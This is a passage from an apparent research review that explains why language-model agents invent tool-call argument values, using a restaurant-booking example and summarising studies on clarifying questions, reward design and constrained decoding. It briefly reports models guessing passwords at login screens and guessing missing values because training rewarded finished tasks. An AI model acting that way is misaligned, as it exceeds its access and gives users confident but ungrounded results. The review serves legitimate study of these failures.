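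Written reasoning adds a second step, because a guess the model writes down becomes part of the context, and the model can then build on it as if the user had said it. The constructed example below shows how this could happen when a user asks for a table at Rossi's and gives the day and time but not the number of guests.

| Line | What the model writes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants a table at Rossi's on Friday at 19:30. | the user's messages |
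| 2 | Today is Wednesday 7 October, so Friday is 9 October. | today's date and the calendar |
| 3 | The tool also needs a party size. | the schema |
| 4 | Dinner bookings are usually for two. | general knowledge, nothing about this user |
| 5 | The party size is 2. | line 4 only |
| 6 | Two people don't need the group menu, so I can book now. | line 5 |
| 7 | The call to `book_table`, with `party_size=2` | lines 5 and 6 |

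The mistake happens between lines 4 and 5, where the word "usually" disappears. Even if 60% of dinner bookings are for two, the guess is wrong for four users in ten. By line 6 the model is drawing conclusions from the invented number, and nothing after that would prompt it to go back to the missing party size.

A better reasoner that compares the schema with the request at line 3 may notice that the user didn't say how many people are coming, and ask. But the same skill can produce a more convincing justification for guessing. The model could write that the user asked for "a table" rather than a large one, that Friday evening suggests a date, and that a restaurant can usually add a chair. These points are all reasonable, but they don't establish the number of people. Someone checking the model's work would still find this reasoning harder to fault than a bare "2".

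Lines 2 and 5 also look alike because both give a value that the user never stated. Line 2 is sound because only one date fits the premises, but line 5 doesn't follow from line 4, which is compatible with any party size. A model has to tell these cases apart to make useful inferences without inventing values, and skill at writing plausible steps doesn't guarantee that it can.

If this account is right, models should put ungrounded values under valid argument names and then make further errors that depend on those values. There is some evidence for the further errors. The agent that invented an identifier for a factory's bonding station then praised the station's quality, and models answered less accurately when researchers put a false statement in their context. The prediction about ungrounded values fits less well with the biomedical tool tests, where eight of nine models invented missing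 values less often with reasoning on. In those models, reasoning evidently did more to help them notice missing values than to help them justify invented ones.

### Rewards for finished tasks

Ravikumar's explanation of *The Reasoning Trap* puts the cause in the reward instead. Suppose a training task needs a party size that the request doesn't give, and a guess has probability $p$ of matching the reference answer. A matching call earns 1, a wrong call costs $c$, and a question earns $a$. On average, guessing pays better than asking when

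$$p - (1-p)c > a, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}$$

If training gives 1 point for a correct call and nothing for a wrong call or a question, guessing scores better on average than asking whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model therefore doesn't need to be over-confident to guess, because guessing is the better policy even when it estimates its chance of being right at one in five. Deducting 1 point for a wrong call would make guessing worthwhile only above a 50% chance of success, and also giving 0.5 points for a question would raise that threshold to 75%.

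If the reward explanation is right, models should therefore ask too few questions and refuse too rarely, as well as make up argument values. The guessed passwords at Anthropic's login screens fit this explanation well, because training had rewarded such guesses.

However, the reward can't be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues used the same reward in both SynTool runs. Their DPO repair partly worked, which fits the reward explanation, but training a model to report that a tool is missing would also help if the cause were overconfidence instead.

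### Prompting a model to ask

Wang and colleagues tested a remedy called Ask-when-Needed in a paper revised in April 2026. To learn how requests go wrong, they had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real web services. Of the faulty requests, 56.0% lacked key information, 17.3% contained an error and 15.3% asked for something the tools couldn't do. The remaining 11.3% were ambiguous, for example because several versions of a film shared the title given. The researchers then built the NoisyToolBench benchmark by introducing these faults into 200 clear requests and writing the question a model should ask about each.

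Before each tool call, Ask-when-Needed gives the model the request and the tool's documentation, and prompts it to check whether the instructions are clear and complete and not to make the call until they are. The prompt includes examples of each kind of fault in the instructions. The baseline is an ordinary prompt to reason step by step. The table shows the results for requests that lacked key information.

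| Model | Asked the expected question: baseline | With Ask-when-Needed | Made the right calls: baseline | With Ask-when-Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% | 48% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 70% | 40% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 10% | 80% | 22% | 52% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 0% | 78% | 16% | 54% |

Under the baseline prompt, the reasoning models asked much less often. The best comparison is between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because they share a base model. V3 asked the expected question on 22 of what appear to be 50 requests, and R1 on 5. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand such comparisons. With another common prompting method, V3 asked on 42% of the requests and R1 on 2%.

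A model that doesn't ask hasn't necessarily invented a value, though. Under the baseline prompt, R1 took an average of 1.3 actions on these requests (counting text responses, questions and tool calls), while V3 took 4.2. At least 70% of R1's runs must therefore have consisted of a single action, and in some of them R1 may have answered without using a tool. Wang and colleagues don't break down what the models did instead of asking, so their results don't give a rate of hallucinated arguments.

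The reasoning models did no better when the available tools couldn't do the task. Under the baseline prompt, neither of them ever told the user so, while GPT-4o did 10% of the time and V3 did 30% of the time. Ask-when-Needed raised the rate to 84% for R1 but only 40% for o3-mini. This part of the test concerns tool hallucination, and its results are consistent with *The Reasoning Trap*.

R1 and o3-mini could identify the missing detail, since they asked the right question on about four-fifths of the incomplete requests once the prompt told them to check. The gain fits the over-confidence and reward accounts equally well. If R1 had been filling gaps without noticing them, an instruction to check each argument would help it notice. If it had noticed the gaps but learned in training that questions earn no reward, an instruction to ask would tell it to behave differently. Ask-when-Needed combines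 the check with permission to ask, so its success can't show which one mattered.

A better test would add only the check, by having the model list every required argument the user hadn't supplied and then continue under its ordinary instructions. If it lists the party size as missing and still books for two, it has detected the gap and acted anyway, as the reward account predicts. If it leaves the party size off the list, it has missed the gap. Research outside tool use points towards the first outcome. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* found that reasoning models often have an internal signal that a question is unsolvable but don't act on it.

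Telling models to ask questions could also lead them to ask when a request is already complete. In a control test on 200 clear requests, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 54% to 51% with Ask-when-Needed, and V3's stayed at 64%. These rates don't measure how often the models asked needless questions, and the published control omits both reasoning models.

### Choosing which argument to ask about

A model that asks clarifying questions can still ask about the wrong argument. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAGE-Agent, a method that uses the schema to choose which argument to ask about. The model first writes one or more candidate calls and marks any value it doesn't know as unknown. A program then gives each candidate a certainty score by multiplying the certainties of its arguments. A value the model has filled in counts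 as 1. An unknown value with $n$ possible settings counts as $1/n$, and one with unlimited settings counts as 0.0001.

The model also proposes questions, and the program scores each question $q$ by how much its answer should help, less a penalty for repetition:

$$\text{score}(q) = \sum_m \max_{c \in C_m} \pi_c - \max_c \pi_c - \lambda\, n(q)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the certainty of candidate $c$, and each $C_m$ is the group of candidates that would remain after one possible answer. The first two terms together give the expected value of perfect information, a standard measure of how useful an answer is expected to be. The last term subtracts $\lambda$, set at 0.5, for each time the agent has already asked about the same argument.

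Suppose Rossi's takes parties of one to eight, and its tool also requires a choice between an indoor and an outdoor table. If the user has specified neither, there are 16 possible bookings, each with a probability of 1/16. Learning the party size would leave two bookings and raise the probability of the likeliest one to 1/2, a gain of 0.44. Learning the seating would leave eight and raise it to only 1/8, a gain of 0.06. The agent therefore asks about the party size first. It makes the call once one booking is certain enough or no remaining question would help enough to justify asking it.

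The program treats all unknown values as equally likely, so it doesn't favor a party of two for being common. This removes one reason to guess, but only if the model marks the value as unknown. If the model writes 2 in the candidate call, the program treats the number as certain, and no question follows. The method therefore can't detect the kind of overconfidence in line 5 of the constructed example.

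Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on a new benchmark, ClarifyBench, in which a language model plays the user. To create some of the ambiguous requests, they removed up to three argument values from a recorded tool call and had GPT-4o write a request that left those values out. The table shows how GPT-4o handled the ambiguous requests with three methods.

| Method | Questions per task | Arguments that matched the reference | Tool calls with correct arguments |
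|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with a tool for asking | 2.68 | 62.6% | 42.9% |
| Agent prompted with schema details | 2.56 | 68.0% | 55.7% |
| SAGE-Agent | 1.39 | 71.8% | 59.7% |

The basic agent asked nearly twice as many questions as SAGE-Agent and still got more arguments wrong, so asking too few questions can't explain most of its errors. This is evidence against a simple version of the reward account, at least for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. SAGE-Agent's advantage over the schema prompt is less certain, because its lead of four percentage points is small compared with the variation between tasks.

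SAGE-Agent's results also depend on GPT-4o marking gaps as unknown. GPT-4o can evidently recognise many gaps when its output has a place to record them, which an ordinary tool call often lacks. Without the penalty for repeated questions, the agent asked more questions but its calls didn't improve much, so many of the extra questions were redundant. Even when requests were complete, SAGE-Agent asked 1.08 questions per task and the basic agent asked 2.15.

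A second experiment in the same paper tests more directly how rewards affect whether a model asks questions. Suri and colleagues used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models on about 9,000 examples from When2Call, a dataset that has the model choose between calling a tool, asking a question, declining and answering directly. Their standard reward gives up to 4.5 for a correct call and up to 4.25 for a call to the right tool with wrong arguments, so inventing a party size lowers the maximum reward by only 0.25.

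The alternative, certainty-weighted reward multiplies the standard reward for a call by the certainty of the best candidate, and the standard reward for a question by one minus that certainty. With 16 equally likely bookings, a call would get 1/16 of its standard reward and a question 15/16. The 7B model chose the right action 36.7% of the time before training, 45.1% after training with the standard reward, and 62.9% after training with the certainty-weighted one.

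These figures come from the best of three runs, but they are good evidence that the reward affects whether a model asks or acts. They don't show that ordinary reasoning training makes models ask less. The standard reward also improved the choice of action, probably because, unlike a reward for finished tasks alone, it gave separate credit for choosing the right kind of action. The accuracy scores don't cover the argument values in the calls.

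### Learned habits and constrained decoding

The habit explanation applies mainly to argument names. In the renaming study by Qi and colleagues, models invented these names more often as their habits grew stronger. Reasoning training in a harness that tolerates mistakes could strengthen such habits, and Ronacher suspects this happened with the newer Claude models.

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, tested what happens when models are prevented from inventing names. They gave 24 open models 395 tasks that required code to call one of four web services, including Google Calendar and Slack. In the version closest to a tool call, the prompt gave the address of the right function, and the model only had to add the arguments. The researchers converted each service's specification into patterns and blocked any token that would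 violate those patterns.

The table gives averages of the published per-model figures for the 23 models that could run with the constraints. It covers only code that ran.

| Measure | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments with a name that the specification doesn't define | 18% | 0% |
| Expected argument names that the model included | 63% | 97% |
| Correct values among arguments with a correct name | 90% | 93% |

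The constraints eliminated invented names, as their design guarantees, but barely improved the values. In Code Llama 7B, value accuracy fell from 73% to 65%. The value figures with and without the constraints cover different sets of arguments, because the constrained models included many more of the expected arguments and produced more code that failed to run. Still, wrong names don't fully explain the wrong values.

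Fixing the names raised the average share of fully correct answers on these tasks from 26% to 57%. Constrained Code Llama 70B reached 72%, ahead of unconstrained GPT-4o at 59%. The gains were smaller on a second set of 28 tasks drawn from public code, where the models had done better to begin with.

However, the unconstrained models in this study had to recall each service's arguments from training, whereas in a normal tool call the schema is in the context. An invented name could therefore reflect missing knowledge rather than a habit that overrode the schema.

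A further experiment partly separates these causes. Maninger and colleagues added retrieved documentation for five functions to the prompt, which reduced the share of answers with an undefined argument by 60%. Many of the invented names therefore came from not having the definition. The right function was among the five on about 95% of tasks, so missing documentation can't explain most of the errors that remained. Habit may account for some of them, but the models could also have confused one function's arguments with another's.

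The documentation also raised the share of unnecessary arguments from about 5% to 10%. One common addition was "opt_pretty", an optional Asana setting that makes responses easier to read during debugging. Maninger and colleagues suspect that models treat the documentation as guidance and include as much of it as possible. When the prompt named the function, adding documentation to constrained decoding lowered average correctness by 14%.

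None of these models had reasoning training, and the researchers chose versions without chat training. The results show what a constraint can fix, but not whether reasoning makes invented names more or less common.

### Why a schema can't make a value true

Constrained decoding has the same limit as a schema check because it works only with the text of a call. If one user wants a table for two, another wants one for six, and the model writes `party_size=2` for both, the calls are identical, so the constraint has to accept both.

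Tighter constraints can rule out more wrong values. A developer could limit `restaurant_id` to identifiers that exist in the booking system, which would block "rossi_001", but the model could still choose another restaurant's identifier. Some limits are also hard to enforce automatically. For example, the Google Calendar specification gives its cap of 250 entries per page of results only in a written description, which Maninger and colleagues don't convert into a constraint.

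Their constraints also prevent a model from closing the argument list until it has included every required argument. This helped in their tests because every task supplied the information needed. When a required value is missing, as at Rossi's, the same rule can make invented values more likely, even though it eliminates invented argument names.

### Drift during long reasoning

Tool definitions usually come early in the context, and the call comes after the reasoning. As the reasoning grows longer, it may influence the call more than the definitions do. The model might then use an argument name from its reasoning, miscopy a value, or call a function it had only been thinking about. If this explanation is right, all these errors should become more common as the reasoning gets longer, and repeating the schema just before the call should reduce them.

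Qi's 7B model failed more often after longer reasoning, even when it was given the function's name, and Ye and colleagues saw two capable models replace values that the prompt had specified. But in Qi's tests the model still ranked the right function first among the listed names, so the definitions still influenced its choice. Repeating the format instructions before the call didn't help, but those instructions aren't the schema. Repeating the schema itself would be the most direct test of the account, and that hasn't been done.

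In the biomedical tool tests, by contrast, all three models that invented argument names did so less often with reasoning on. Drift may therefore mainly affect small models that researchers force to keep writing, or particular models that rework a correct answer.

Drift is also a third possible explanation for the improvement in asking under Ask-when-Needed. The method's extra step presents the tool's documentation shortly before the call, which should help a model that has lost track of the definitions. The improvement therefore doesn't show what caused the original errors.

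### Errors that come from the measurement

Longer runs and judges that reject sound inferences could create some of the apparent link, even if stronger models fill in arguments as carefully as weaker ones. If these artefacts explained the link, it would disappear when researchers compared the same calls and accepted values that follow from the context.

Results on NoisyToolBench show that scoring can mislead. On requests with missing information, o3-mini never asked the expected question but made all the right calls 16% of the time. On requests that could refer to several things, R1 asked 2% of the time and made the right calls 28% of the time. Wang and colleagues credit the models' reasoning ability. A model may have worked out the missing value, or chosen the most obvious film when several fit the request, but it may also have guessed luckily. Scoring by calls counts even the lucky guesses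 as successes, while all these runs fail if the model is scored on whether it asked.

The automated scoring also adds some noise. A program decides whether a model's question is close enough to the expected one, and GPT-4o judges the tool calls. This system agreed with human annotators in 90% of 50 checked cases, but 50 cases are too few to rule out a bias against one model's style of asking.

Exact matching can also exaggerate the harm from extra arguments. In the web service study, a request that does everything the user wanted counts as incorrect if it includes an unneeded setting such as "opt_pretty". Part of the loss from adding documentation may therefore be harmless to users.

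Miscounting inferences as inventions can't explain all the results. Every call in the test for *The Reasoning Trap* was a mistake, so miscounting can't account for the sharp rise in tool hallucination there. Tzanis and Klontzas required a source for each value, which should have penalised inference, but reasoning still lowered the rate of invention in most models.

### The five explanations compared

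The evidence in the table comes from different models and tests, so it can't rank the explanations by how many errors each causes.

| Explanation | Predicted error | Best evidence for | Best evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess becomes a fact | ungrounded values, then later steps that rely on them | an agent invented a factory station's identifier and then praised the station's quality | eight of nine models invented missing values less often with reasoning on (Tzanis and Klontzas) |
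| Training rewards finished tasks | too few questions and refusals; ungrounded values | changing only the reward raised correct choices of action from 45.1% to 62.9% (Suri and colleagues) | with the same reward, tool hallucination rose far more when the model wrote out its reasoning (Yin and colleagues) |
| Habits override the schema | invented argument names | invented names rose with the strength of the habit (Qi and colleagues) | larger models had stronger habits but invented fewer names (Qi and colleagues) |
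| Long reasoning drifts from the definitions | wrong tools, names and values, increasing with length | a 7B model failed more often after longer reasoning, even with the function name supplied (Qi) | all three models that invented names did so less often with reasoning on (Tzanis and Klontzas) |
| Measurement artefacts | apparent inventions that fairer scoring would remove | o3-mini made the right calls on 16% of incomplete requests without asking the expected question (Wang and colleagues) | reasoning reduced invention even when every value needed a source (Tzanis and Klontzas) |
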